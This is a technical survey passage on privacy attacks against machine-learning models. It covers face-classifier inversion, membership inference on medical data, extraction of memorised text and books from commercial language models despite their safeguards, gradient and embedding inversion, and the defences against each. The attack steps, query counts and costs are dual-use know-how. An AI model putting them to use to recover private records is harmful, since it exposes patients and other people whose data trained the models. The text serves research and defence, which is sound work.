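The image attacks described so far all calculate gradients, which normally requires the model's parameters. An attacker who sees only confidence scores can estimate the gradient by changing each pixel slightly in turn and checking how the score changes. This takes about two queries per pixel, or roughly 20,600 for each step of the 2015 face attack. The table gives the average number of steps and the running time when the attacker has the parameters, and the number of queries that the same number of steps would take without them.

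| Network | Error on new photographs | Steps per face | Time with the parameters | Queries without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 7.5% | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds | about 115,000 |
| One hidden layer | 4.2% | 3,096 | 21.6 minutes | about 64 million |
| Two hidden layers | 3.3% | 4,729 | 11.5 minutes | about 97 million |

Fredrikson and colleagues ran this version on the first network in about a minute per face, and the pictures looked identical to those made with the parameters. They calculated that a face from either of the other two networks would take 50 to 80 days.

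A generator reduces the number of queries because the attacker estimates the effect of changing each number in z rather than each pixel. If z has 512 numbers, a common size, a step takes about 1,000 queries, however many pixels the picture has. Fang and colleagues also describe attackers who use heuristic searches instead of gradients. In another approach, the attacker sends the model many pictures, records the scores and trains a second network to turn scores back into pictures. This can reconstruct a private picture if the attacker has obtained the model's scores for it, but it has mostly worked on fairly shallow networks and black-and-white images.

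If a service returns only a name, changing one pixel slightly will almost never alter the answer, so the attacker learns nothing about the gradient. Kahla and colleagues found a way round this in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (2022). The attacker generates random faces until the model gives one the victim's name. The attack then tests a set of points at a fixed distance around z, the generator input that produced that face. Points that get another name show where the boundary is, and the attack moves away from them. Once every point gets the victim's name, it tests points further out. The search moves towards the middle of the region that the model assigns to the victim, where the face is likely to be more typical of that person.

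Testing 32 points at each of 1,000 steps would take 32,000 queries. Finding the first face would take about 1,000 more if the model recognised 1,000 people and random faces were equally likely to get any of their names. The total, about 33,000, is roughly 2,000 times smaller than the 64 million queries in the table, even though each answer contains less information. The reduction comes from the generator, so an attacker without suitable public photographs wouldn't get it.

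### What the usual score counts

To test an attack on hundreds of people, researchers usually replace human judges with a second classifier that recognises the same people. The attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that this classifier gives the intended name. In *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) give their second classifier a different design from the target model and train it on separate data, so the two are less likely to make the same mistakes.

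The two classifiers can still make some of the same mistakes. The attack searches for whatever raises the target classifier's confidence, which may include faint patterns that the second classifier also responds to but that a person would not see as a likeness. The attack then scores as a success although nobody could recognise the victim. The score also doesn't separate what came from the target classifier from what the generator had already learned from public photographs. If those photographs included the victim, the attack may only be reproducing a face that was already public. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the victims out of the generator's training data.

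An attack can get a perfect score without recovering any photograph from the training set. Suppose the training data contain ten photographs of one person, including one taken in a hospital bed, and an attack produces 100 pictures that all get the right name, for an accuracy of 100%. If all 100 show much the same smiling face from the front, the attacker has learned what the person generally looks like but may know nothing about the hospital photograph. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* calls reconstructions of this kind "class representatives".

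Shumaker and colleagues found that attack accuracy can also disagree with other measures of harm. They attacked three common image classifiers that recognised ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Besides attack accuracy, they measured whether a model that describes pictures in words could identify the classes from the reconstructions, and whether an attacker could use the reconstructions to build a copy of the classifier. Of the three, a network called VGG16 leaked least by attack accuracy alone, but most when they averaged all their measures.

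Making 50 or 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 had no significant effect on any of the measures. If the number of reconstructions measures the attacker's effort, the degradation curve is already flat at 10 per class, and limiting attackers to that number would not have protected this classifier.

### Recovering particular photographs

Most inversion attacks on classifiers do not fully reconstruct training samples, although Fang and colleagues write that inversion lets an attacker do so. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person's general appearance from the private content of a single picture and proposes a score for each training picture. The score reflects how close the reconstructions are to that picture and how varied they are. By this measure, many training pictures were resistant to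 even the most advanced attack.

The same researchers then adapted the generator to recover more of the training pictures, and they report better results than earlier attacks on several measures. Defenders can also use their score to identify the pictures most at risk. An average over the whole dataset would hide these pictures, just as overall accuracy can hide a backdoor.

In *TLDR*, Suhail, Gupta and Sethi (2026) try to recover training pictures from a classifier's parameters alone, without public photographs or a ready-made generator. Earlier attempts under these conditions had worked only on simple two-class networks with small training sets. The new method extends to several designs, more classes and larger datasets. The researchers report high structural similarity, a measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure, between the results and the training pictures. High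 similarity alone can't prove that the method has recovered a particular picture, because images of the same class may be alike anyway. A more convincing test is to check whether the results are closer to training pictures than to unseen pictures of the same class, the comparison Yeom and colleagues recommend for attributes.

### Access, public data and deployed services

The clearest reconstructions come from attackers who have the model's parameters, a large set of public pictures of the same kind as the private ones, and a generator trained on those public pictures. To target a particular person, they must also know which of the model's outputs corresponds to that person. The attacks need only modest computing power. On two older graphics processors, one attack that Shumaker and colleagues ran took about 12 hours to make ten pictures for each of ten classes, and a more thorough version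 took 37 hours.

An attacker who can also tamper with the training data may need to know less about the target. Fang and colleagues describe an attack on linear regression, the type of formula used for warfarin dosing, that requires no knowledge of the target's other attributes. The attacker first estimates the model's coefficients by querying it, then adds poisoned examples that weaken its dependence on those other attributes. The retrained model depends mainly on the sensitive attribute, so its answers reveal much more about it.

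Releasing a model's parameters removes the main practical obstacle to inversion. The attacker can run as many queries as the hardware allows, and the developer has no log of them. This also applies to models inside devices. Shumaker and colleagues point out that an enemy could capture a military system and read the parameters from it.

A service that keeps its parameters private can limit queries, charge for them and watch for unusual patterns. At a dollar per thousand queries, the 64 million queries in the table would cost $64,000 for one face, but a label-only search with 33,000 queries would cost $33. Price alone won't stop the second attack. Returning only labels won't either, though it makes the attacker depend more on good public data.

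The danger also depends on what the categories are. If each category is a person, an attacker who recovers a typical image from it sees that person's face. If the categories are skin diseases, the attacker may only get a typical rash that belongs to no particular patient, so patients are at risk mainly if the attack can recover individual photographs.

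## Recovering individual records from text models, shared updates and embeddings

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) uses "model inversion" only for attacks that recover the general features of a category. For a skin-disease classifier, these might be the features of a typical rash, which identify nobody. But the classifier may still reveal that a particular patient's photograph was in its training data, and other systems leak passages of text, the records behind a training update or a sentence that a user typed. None of these leaks is inversion in the narrow sense, though some of the attacks also work backwards from a model's output to an input. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader term, "data reconstruction", which covers both the inversion of classifiers and attacks on shared updates.

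### Testing whether a record was in the training data

Wen and colleagues call membership inference a decision problem because the attacker already has the record, whereas reconstruction is a search problem because the attacker has to find it.

The simplest test of whether a record was in the training data is to check whether the model's loss on it is low. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The test was right 60% of the time on an equal mix of pictures from the training data and pictures outside it. But of the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48% came from the training data. Some pictures are so easy that a model classifies them confidently whether or not it was trained on them.

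The likelihood-ratio test takes the difficulty of each record into account:

1. The attacker collects data similar to the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains many models on random parts of these data, some with the record in question and some without it.
3. Each model gives its confidence c in the record's correct label. The attacker converts it to a score s = ln(c/(1 − c)), because these scores roughly follow a bell curve.
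4. The attacker calculates the mean and variance of the scores for the models trained with the record, and again for those trained without it.
5. The attacker queries the target model and compares how well its score fits the two curves:

Λ = p(s | trained with the record) / p(s | trained without the record)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but misses more records.

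An unusual X-ray might have scores that average 4 in models trained with it and 2 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If the target model's score is 4.5, Λ is about 20. For an ordinary X-ray, the averages might be 6 and 5.9. A score of 6 then gives a Λ of about 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing. The simple loss test would pick the ordinary X-ray as the more likely training record, because the model is more confident about it.

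If one candidate in 100 was in the training data, a ratio of 20 raises the probability that this X-ray was included from 1% to only about 17%.

Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong way to judge these attacks. One attack might identify 0.1% of people with certainty and guess at random for everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. The researchers therefore measured how many training records an attack finds while raising very few false alarms. By that measure, their test was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks.

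A version that needs less computation uses only models trained without the record and checks whether the target's score is surprisingly high compared with theirs. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the test's success is closely related to the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. A developer can calculate this ratio without running an attack, but it could miss a few badly exposed people because it compares two averages.

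### Patients hidden by the average

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, looked for such people in seven clinical datasets, which included chest X-rays, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients, so about 100 models had seen any given record and 100 had not. They could then calculate how well the likelihood-ratio test would work on each record:

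AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out))

Here μ and σ² are the means and variances of the record's scores from models trained with and without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the probability that a model trained on the record scores higher on it than a model that has never seen it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The unusual X-ray in the example above would get 0.92 and the ordinary one 0.53. Each patient's risk was the highest value among that patient's records.

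The attack did little better than chance across all records, but it was close to perfect for a few patients in every dataset. Taking the highest value favours patients with many records, but Knolle and colleagues report small standard errors, so random variation is unlikely to explain values near 1.

More powerful models exposed more patients. On a dataset of about 16,500 skin photographs, no patient had a value of 0.95 or more with the smallest network. The share was about 1 in 10,000 with a larger network, 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer (a newer design), and 1 in 10 when the same transformer received images twice as wide and high. Diagnostic performance also improved. The researchers attribute the trend to model capacity, but the last and largest increase came with more detailed images. They treated every photograph as a separate patient because the dataset has no patient identifiers.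 A much larger set of chest X-rays showed a similar trend with lower risks.

Small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared there 126% more often than in the whole dataset. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often, although the models predicted breast density and never received the tumour findings. One explanation is that a model has to fit unusual cases closely to perform well on similar cases later.

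An attacker who has the record needs to query the target model only once, and newer versions of the test need only one or two reference models. Knolle and colleagues used one ready-made reference model to attack two public chest X-ray models and achieved overall AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. But the training records and the unseen records came from different hospitals, so part of this success may reflect differences between the hospitals' images.

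Knowing that a person's record was in the training data reveals little about them if the model was trained on the general population. If the model was trained only on cancer patients to predict their response to immunotherapy, membership in the training data reveals that the person has or had cancer.

### Text that a model has memorised

Wen and colleagues cite Feldman's definition of memorisation as the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the probability that it does so without training on it. Training-data extraction goes further than membership inference because it obtains the record from the model itself. Unlike the inversion of a classifier, it can recover a particular document instead of a typical one.

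Repetition makes memorisation more likely. Each time a passage appears in training, an update slightly raises the probability the model assigns to each next token in it. A passage with a thousand copies gets a thousand such updates, and a record in a small fine-tuning set gets one on every pass through the data.

A small rise in these probabilities can let an attacker recover much more text. If a model gives each of the next 50 tokens in a record a probability of 0.9, it will write all 50 correctly about 0.5% of the time. At 0.99, it will do so about 60% of the time.

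The usual test gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it writes the other 50 exactly (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). *SoK* (2023), a review of memorisation, cites a finding that the open model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training data. The test suits developers, who have the training text. An outsider may not know the first half of a private document, so the share of passages that pass doesn't measure how much an attacker could extract.

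*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) recovered names, phone numbers and addresses from OpenAI's GPT-2. It also recovered random strings found in only one training document, but a document can repeat a string many times, so this doesn't show that one appearance is enough for a model to memorize it. Some of the recovered text had already disappeared from the web. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) obtained more than 10,000 distinct training passages from ChatGPT for $200, including personal information about dozens of people.

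Recent work has concentrated on books. Cooper and colleagues showed in 2025 that the open model Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce entire books almost word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) then tested four commercial models, counting only long passages that closely matched the original. The best runs on the first Harry Potter novel recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

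Those figures are far from typical. The researchers tried eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that Llama had memorised heavily, and most experiments recovered 10% or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models by risk. The tests took place in August and September 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Different companies' models seem to memorise much the same text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) compared three commercial models after fine-tuning and found that the amounts recovered from each book had a correlation of 0.90 or more across the models. The most likely reason is shared training data. About 61% of the recovered passages did not appear in two large collections of web text, but 80 of the 81 books were in Books3 or LibGen, two online book collections. The models therefore probably trained on complete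 copies, not just on quotations from websites.

Unlike a famous novel, a private email may appear only once in the training data, so success in extracting novels is a poor guide to the risk for emails. That success shows that a commercial model's safeguards can fail to stop extraction, but not how often private records can be extracted.

### What a shared update reveals

Hospitals that can't pool their records can train a model together through federated learning. A server sends the current model to each participant, or client. Each client calculates gradients on its own records and sends the gradients back, and the server averages them to update the model. The records stay where they are, but the gradients depend on them.

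A model with one layer shows how much a gradient can reveal. Suppose the model predicts w·x + b, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(w·x + b − y)². Writing e for the error w·x + b − y, the gradients are

∂ℓ/∂w = e·x and ∂ℓ/∂b = e

Unless the error is zero, anyone who has both gradients can divide the first by the second to get the record x. If x is (3, 5), y is 6, w is (1, 1) and b is 0, the prediction is 8 and the error is 2. The client sends the gradients (6, 10) and 2. The server divides them to get (3, 5), then subtracts the error from the prediction to get the label, 6.

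Larger batches make this harder. A second record, (1, 4), also with the label 6, has an error of −1. The gradients for the two records add up to (5, 6) and 1. Dividing the first sum by the second gives (5, 6), which matches neither record.

Deeper networks also leak information about their inputs. In *iDLG*, Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) showed that gradients reveal the correct labels in classifiers that use the standard loss. For a single example, a training step raises the score of the correct category and lowers the others, so the direction of the change identifies the label. In a language model, each token has its own row in the input layer, so the gradient of this layer can reveal exactly which tokens were in the training sample, as *Learning to Invert* (2022) explains. The attacker still has to work out their order.

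Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, recovered whole inputs by searching for a made-up record (x′, y′) whose gradient matches the shared gradient g. The search minimises

‖∇ℓ(x′, y′) − g‖²

An attack on shared gradients recovered images pixel by pixel and text token by token. Like the inversion of a classifier, it keeps the model fixed and adjusts the input. Many different faces can lead a classifier to assign high confidence to a name, but far fewer inputs produce a given gradient, so the search can recover the client's own record instead of a typical member of its category.

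Most of this research assumes that the server is the attacker. An "honest-but-curious" server follows the rules and studies the updates it receives. A malicious server alters the model to make clients leak more. This attack is more powerful, but clients may detect it if they can inspect the model, as *TIGER* (2026) notes. *DAGER* (2024) was the first method to recover whole batches of text exactly, and it handled up to 128 texts with an honest-but-curious server.

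Another client has a harder task because it sees only the average of everyone's gradients. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, explain that DAGER fails once the number of tokens approaches the model's hidden dimension, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each token. The combined tokens from several clients easily exceed that limit.

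Their own attack overcomes this limit by removing sentences from the average in stages. The attacking client works out the average gradient from the change in the model and subtracts its own contribution. The program then generates candidate sentences and keeps those whose gradients appear in the average at a consistent strength. It subtracts these gradients too, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find, and repeats the search. In a test with 128 film-review sentences from four clients, the first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly and later passes recovered another 49, with no false ones. The paper's abstract gives a recovery rate of up to 80.2% for averages with as many as four times more tokens than the hidden dimension, but the attack did better in some tests above the old limit, including one where it recovered 123 of 128 sentences from emails.

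These results apply to a narrow set of conditions:

- **Models:** the full attack requires an architecture that computes two parts of each layer in parallel, and the researchers tested it on Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B. On GPT-2, which has a different architecture, a reduced version proposed 57 sentences, of which 38 were right.
- **Text length:** most tests used sequences of at most 8 or 16 tokens. In a separate test on emails, the attack recovered everything up to 48 tokens, but recovery dropped sharply at 96, where a third of the accepted sentences were wrong.
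- **Updates:** the server must combine the clients' gradients by simple or weighted averaging. With a different update rule, FedAdam, the attack recovered nothing, though Shrikanth and colleagues caution that another attack might allow for that rule.
- **Noise:** adding random noise to the gradients reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. Clipping, which limits the size of a gradient, had no effect.

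Within these limits, averaging over more sentences gives more protection. With 512 sentences of at most 8 tokens, the attack recovered 43.2% when the researchers reached that total by adding clients and 40.8% when they did so by adding sentences per client. At much larger totals, recovery approached zero. A federation with many clients may therefore still be exposed if each contributes only a few short sentences per round.

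Federated learning also does nothing to stop attacks on the finished model. Knolle and colleagues point out that their membership test works the same way wherever the training records were stored.

### Turning stored vectors back into text and DNA

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a model computes from an input so that similar inputs tend to get similar vectors. Search systems and chatbots use embeddings to find relevant documents. Some organisations store or share embeddings instead of the original text because they assume that nobody can recover the text from them.

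An attacker who steals the embedding vectors of private texts and knows which model produced them can train a decoder network to recover the texts. The attacker sends the same model a large collection of other texts, stores each text with its vector, and trains the decoder to predict the text from the vector. The attacker then runs the decoder on the stolen vectors.

Morris and colleagues improved on this in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) by having the decoder revise its guess repeatedly. In each round, the attack embeds the current guess, compares the result with the stolen vector and revises the text. For passages of 32 tokens, the first guess was never exactly right. The attack recovered 40.2% of passages exactly after 20 rounds, and barely more after 50. Keeping several candidate texts at each round raised this to 92.0%.

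Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, used the same method with up to five correction rounds and one candidate at a time. They tested 800 texts of each kind, each 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share recovered exactly, ignoring capital letters and surrounding spaces.

| Embedding model | Health-related prompts | General prompts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
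| Mistral mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base (open model) | 14.8% | 11.1% |

The health prompts were questions about medical topics, not patient notes, and many began with stock phrases, which may have made them easier to recover. Elaasar and Lopes trained one decoder for each model, so another attack or training run might rank the models differently. Training the decoder for OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

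DNA embeddings can reveal both a sequence and the person it came from. In *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026) considered an institution that shares embeddings of short DNA sequences instead of the sequences themselves. They trained decoders for three DNA models on pieces of the human reference genome. With Nucleotide Transformer v2, the similarity of the reconstruction to the original (where 1 means identical) fell from 0.98 for 10 letters of DNA to 0.68 for 100. With Evo 2, it fell from almost 1.00 for 15 letters to 0.67 for 100. DNABERT-2 was much harder to invert, at 0.56 to 0.51. Random guesses scored 0.34 to 0.44, so the scores for long sequences overstate how much the decoders recovered.

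An attacker with enough reconstructed sequences could identify people even when the reconstructions were imperfect. The researchers tried to pick out the right person from 1,000 candidates whose DNA the attacker already had, using reconstructed 25-letter sequences from known places in the genome. If those places contained common genetic differences, 32 sequences were enough for 99% accuracy with Evo 2 or Nucleotide Transformer v2, and 256 with DNABERT-2. Randomly chosen places required 512 and 4,096 sequences, respectively. When the attacker also had to work out the locations, accuracy reached 99% for the first two models but stayed below 50% for DNABERT-2.

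Embedding inversion recovers the inputs a model was given to process. These may never have been in any training data, so differential privacy during training doesn't protect them.

The table compares these attacks with the inversion of a classifier.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attack recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion of a classifier | The parameters or many queries, and usually public data of the same kind | A typical example of a category |
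| Membership inference | All or part of the record, at least one query, and one or more reference models | Whether the record was in the training data |
| Training-data extraction | Queries to a generative model that has memorised the text | Passages of training text, exact or nearly so |
| Gradient inversion | A client's update or an average of several, and the model's parameters | Records and labels from the batch behind the update |
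| Embedding inversion | Stored vectors, and access to the model that produced them | Inputs to that model, exact or approximate |

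## Defences against inversion and what they cost

To invert a classifier, an attacker needs either its parameters or a large number of its outputs. A company that keeps the parameters on its own servers can make inversion harder without retraining the model, by returning less information per query or allowing fewer queries. If the parameters are public, the protection has to be built in during training.

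### Rounding, labels and query limits

Some query-only attacks estimate a gradient from small changes in confidence. The number classifier from earlier outputs a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(5−x)) that x belongs to class B, which is 0.119 at x = 3 and 0.130 at x = 3.1. An attacker who sees both values knows to increase x. If the service rounds its scores to one decimal place, both scores are 0.1, and the attacker sees no change until x reaches about 3.3.

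Rounding the model's scores forces the attacker to take larger steps. This seriously hinders an attack that changes one pixel at a time, because a single pixel may never change the rounded score. It matters less if the attacker has a generator, since changing one of the generator's input numbers can alter the whole face.

A service that returns only labels removes the score, so the attacker learns only whether x is above or below 5. Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack shows that this can be enough, because the attacker can still trace where the label changes. A query limit restricts the number of answers without making each one less informative. By the earlier estimate, the label-only attack takes about 33,000 queries. With a limit of 1,000 a day per account, that would take 33 days, or one day if the attacker opened 33 accounts. Query limits do nothing against membership inference, which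 may need only one query.

### Answers by majority vote

A service can also make its labels less sensitive to small changes. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, use a technique called randomised smoothing. For each query, the service makes N copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The answer can't change within a distance R of the input, where

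R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on how often noisy copies get the winning label, p_B is an upper limit for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the winner gets at least 90% and the runner-up at most 10%, R is about 1.28σ. Because the service estimates these limits from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee can fail, with a small probability that the operator chooses in advance.

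Someone who sees only the label can't distinguish the input from any other input within R. This protects the person who submitted the input, but not the people in the training data. To test this defence, Jin and colleagues took a classifier that flags high-risk patients and assumed an attacker who knows everything about a patient except age. The median range of ages consistent with a positive answer grew from 23.5 to 30.0 years, but accuracy fell from 100% to 84.2%, which is a large loss for 6.5 years of extra uncertainty.

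The results against inversion were better. The researchers ran Kahla and colleagues' label-only attack on a classifier that recognises 1,000 celebrities, using 100 noisy copies per query.

| Noise σ | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 100% | 73% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 21% |
| 0.06 | 95.0% | 17% |
| 0.08 | 81.6% | 8% |

The attack's success rate fell to 4% at σ = 0.10, the figure given in the abstract, but accuracy had already dropped to 81.6% at σ = 0.08. Each query also takes 100 times as much computation.

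These measured success rates are not guaranteed, because the service in this experiment always returned a label without checking whether it could certify a distance R. The researchers also didn't adapt the attack to smoothing. An attacker who knew about the smoothing could test points further apart, where the label does change. Smoothing also does little to stop someone from training a copy of the model on its answers, except by making those answers less accurate. An attacker could then try to invert the copy, whose parameters are all available, but the experiments do not cover this.

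### Defences built into the training

Several defences change how an image classifier trains, so they still apply when the attacker has the parameters. Mutual information defence (MID) penalises information about the input that remains in the network's features. BiDO penalises statistical dependence between the input and the features, and rewards dependence between the features and the correct label. TL-DMI starts from a network trained on public images and trains only the later layers on the private ones, so fewer parameters can encode private information.

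Researchers have generally attributed the success of these three methods to the model keeping less information about its training pictures, and so having less to leak. NegLS and Trap-MID instead obstruct the attacker's search. NegLS trains the model to be overconfident, which disturbs the gradual rise in confidence that an attack follows. Trap-MID plants a trigger, much like a backdoor, so that the search finds the trigger pattern instead of a face.

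Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, tested all five defences on a 152-layer network that recognises 530 celebrities. The Plug & Play attack's accuracy, as measured by a second classifier, was 88.2% without a defence, 78.0% with BiDO, 40.1% with Trap-MID, 39.1% with MID, 19.0% with TL-DMI and 16.0% with NegLS. The network's accuracy on new photographs was 95.8% without a defence and between 90.6% and 95.0% with one.

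### Whether less dependence means less leakage

Torp and colleagues then tested the usual explanation for MID, BiDO and TL-DMI. They first calculated HSIC, the measure of dependence that BiDO is supposed to reduce, after each of the network's four main blocks of layers. BiDO slightly increased HSIC in all four. TL-DMI hardly changed it, and MID clearly reduced it only in the last block, from 72.7 to 62.0.

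The researchers also retuned BiDO until HSIC fell below 10 in the first three blocks. Attack accuracy was then 81.5%, slightly worse than with the standard settings. But HSIC stayed at 71.8 in the last block, whose features the network uses to make its decision, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if dependence fell throughout the network.

In another test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures. A network can't learn anything useful from random labels, so it has to memorise each picture's label. This one memorised 99.6% of them, yet the attack failed. On a measure of how far apart two faces are, the reconstructions were 1.25 from the nearest training picture, compared with 0.77 for a normal network.

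A model can memorise its training set and still resist this kind of inversion. But each shuffled label covered photographs of many different people, so the attack had no typical face to find. We can infer little from this result about attacks on individual records, and a membership test might work very well against such a network.

Torp and colleagues deleted 97.8% of the pixels, at the same positions in every picture, before training. The network still reached 91.0% accuracy, and attack accuracy was 59.2%. When they stopped training an undefended network early, at 91.7% accuracy, attack accuracy was 63.4%. Hiding nearly the whole picture gave little more protection than making the model slightly less accurate. The attacker's generator filled in the missing parts, so the attack recovered the person's likeness, not the deleted pixels of any particular photograph.

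### Adversarial robustness and faint patterns

Torp and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps its accuracy when someone slightly alters its inputs to mislead it.

A classifier can recognise a person by features that people also use, such as the shape of the nose, or by faint pixel patterns that tend to occur in that person's photographs but that nobody would notice. Both kinds of feature can work on new pictures, so a model that depends on faint patterns can be accurate. It can also be very easy to mislead, because an attacker can replace those patterns without anyone seeing a difference, while a change to the shape of a nose is visible. The same model is hard to turn into a recognisable portrait, because an inversion attack that raises its confidence mostly recovers the faint patterns.

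To measure robustness, researchers try to change the model's answer to each test picture by altering the picture's pixels, none by more than a fixed limit. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the model still gets right. The usual limit is 8 on a scale of 255, but all the models scored zero or almost zero at that limit, so Torp and colleagues used limits of about 0.6, 0.13 and 0.003.

They compared 18 networks that were either undefended or defended with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. At the limit of 0.13, the large celebrity network had a robust accuracy of 89.9% without a defence, 84.7% with BiDO, 77.0% with MID and 0% with TL-DMI. Attack accuracy fell in the same order. Across all 18 networks, a formula based on ordinary accuracy and robust accuracy at the three limits accounted for about 95% of the variation in attack accuracy (R² ≈ 0.95). Ordinary accuracy contributed almost nothing to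 the prediction.

A formula with five fitted coefficients can be expected to match 18 networks fairly well, so the figure probably overstates how well the formula would predict new cases. The lost robustness also matters less in practice than it sounds. An ordinary image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so it can't represent a change of 0.13, and all these networks, defended or not, already fail against alterations of the usual size. The loss is mainly evidence about which patterns the model uses.

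To test whether faint patterns cause the protection, Torp and colleagues trained ten networks, half of them with an extra loss term that rewards reliance on such patterns. They call this anti-adversarial training, or AT-AT. Attack accuracy fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the version in their main comparison kept 93.9% ordinary accuracy. This is good evidence that shifting a model towards faint patterns can protect the faces, but not that every effective defence has to work this way.

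### Attacks adapted to the defence

Low attack accuracy may only mean that the attack was badly suited to the defence. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed how the attack scores candidate faces and how far it moves at each step, but kept the same target models and generator. They tested 13 training conditions: nine defences, an undefended model, a common augmentation method (MixUp), and two strengths of adversarial training, which trains a model on altered pictures to make it more robust.

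The table gives results for the 152-layer network and the 530 celebrities. The last column uses whichever attack worked best on each model.

| Training | Accuracy on new photographs | Attack accuracy, standard attack | Attack accuracy, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| BiDO | 92.0% | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| MID | 95.0% | 39.1% | 59.0% |
| TL-DMI | 89.1% | 15.1% | 45.9% |
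| NegLS | 91.1% | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| Trap-MID | 92.6% | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| MixUp | 97.1% | 48.8% | 90.6% |
| AT-AT | 94.1% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

Every model except AT-AT leaked 1.16 to 6.59 times as much under the best attack as under the standard one. NegLS had the largest increase, which suggests that its defence mostly worked against one particular search method. Under the best attack, Trap-MID leaked more than an undefended model does under the standard attack. The increases varied between datasets, and on a second set of celebrities NegLS's leakage rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

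Against the best attack, TL-DMI still cut attack accuracy by about half compared with no defence. A buyer should compare defences on the last column, though a more skilled attacker could recover more than those figures show.

The scores also depend on the classifier used to evaluate the reconstructions. Smith and colleagues rescored the same reconstructions with an adversarially trained classifier. Attack accuracy rose from 43.0% to 90.1% for one adversarially trained target and fell from 82.3% to 46.3% for the undefended network.

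Next, the researchers checked whether robustness predicts leakage for models outside the original study. The published formula fitted the wider set poorly under standard testing, with a pseudo-R² (a similar measure of fit) of 0.317. They fitted a new formula to the original three defences and undefended models, and tested it on the other defences, MixUp and adversarial training, leaving out AT-AT. The pseudo-R² was 0.598 with the standard attack and judge, 0.655 with the best attacks, and 0.740 with the best attacks and the robust judge.

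At 0.740, the predictions still typically missed by about 16 percentage points. Part of the improvement may also come from the choice of judge. A robust judge relies on the same visible features as a robust target, so it will tend to find more leakage in robust models. The 0.655 result isn't affected by this and still supports a connection beyond the three original defences.

### How general the trade-off is

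Nearly all this evidence comes from face classifiers whose parameters the attacker knows. Peng and colleagues' account of why some models are easier to invert offers a plausible mechanism, because other research links robustness to gradients that lie close to the surface formed by realistic pictures. In Smith and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, the gradients trace the eyes, nose and mouth. But when the researchers used Peng and colleagues' alignment score to predict leakage in the held-out models, the pseudo-R² was only 0.085. The score may predict leakage so poorly because it depends on the path a particular attack takes.

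Torp and colleagues cite earlier studies in which robust models were more vulnerable to membership inference and to being copied through queries. Two studies found that private training can make models easier to mislead, but another found that privately trained models can be robust.

Jin and colleagues' smoothing makes a classifier's answers more robust and also reduces leakage, which seems to contradict the trade-off. Its robustness comes from majority voting, which hides small changes from an attacker who can only send queries but leaves the network's features as they were. An attacker with the parameters can skip the vote and attack the network directly. Adversarial training changes the features themselves, which lets that attacker reconstruct a clearer face.

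Torp and colleagues leave the question open for language models. A memorised phone number is not a visible feature of a category, and there is no obvious reason why resistance to tiny changes in pictures should determine whether someone can extract it. The results are best read as a warning to anyone who publicly releases an adversarially trained face classifier, and not yet as a general law.

### Differential privacy

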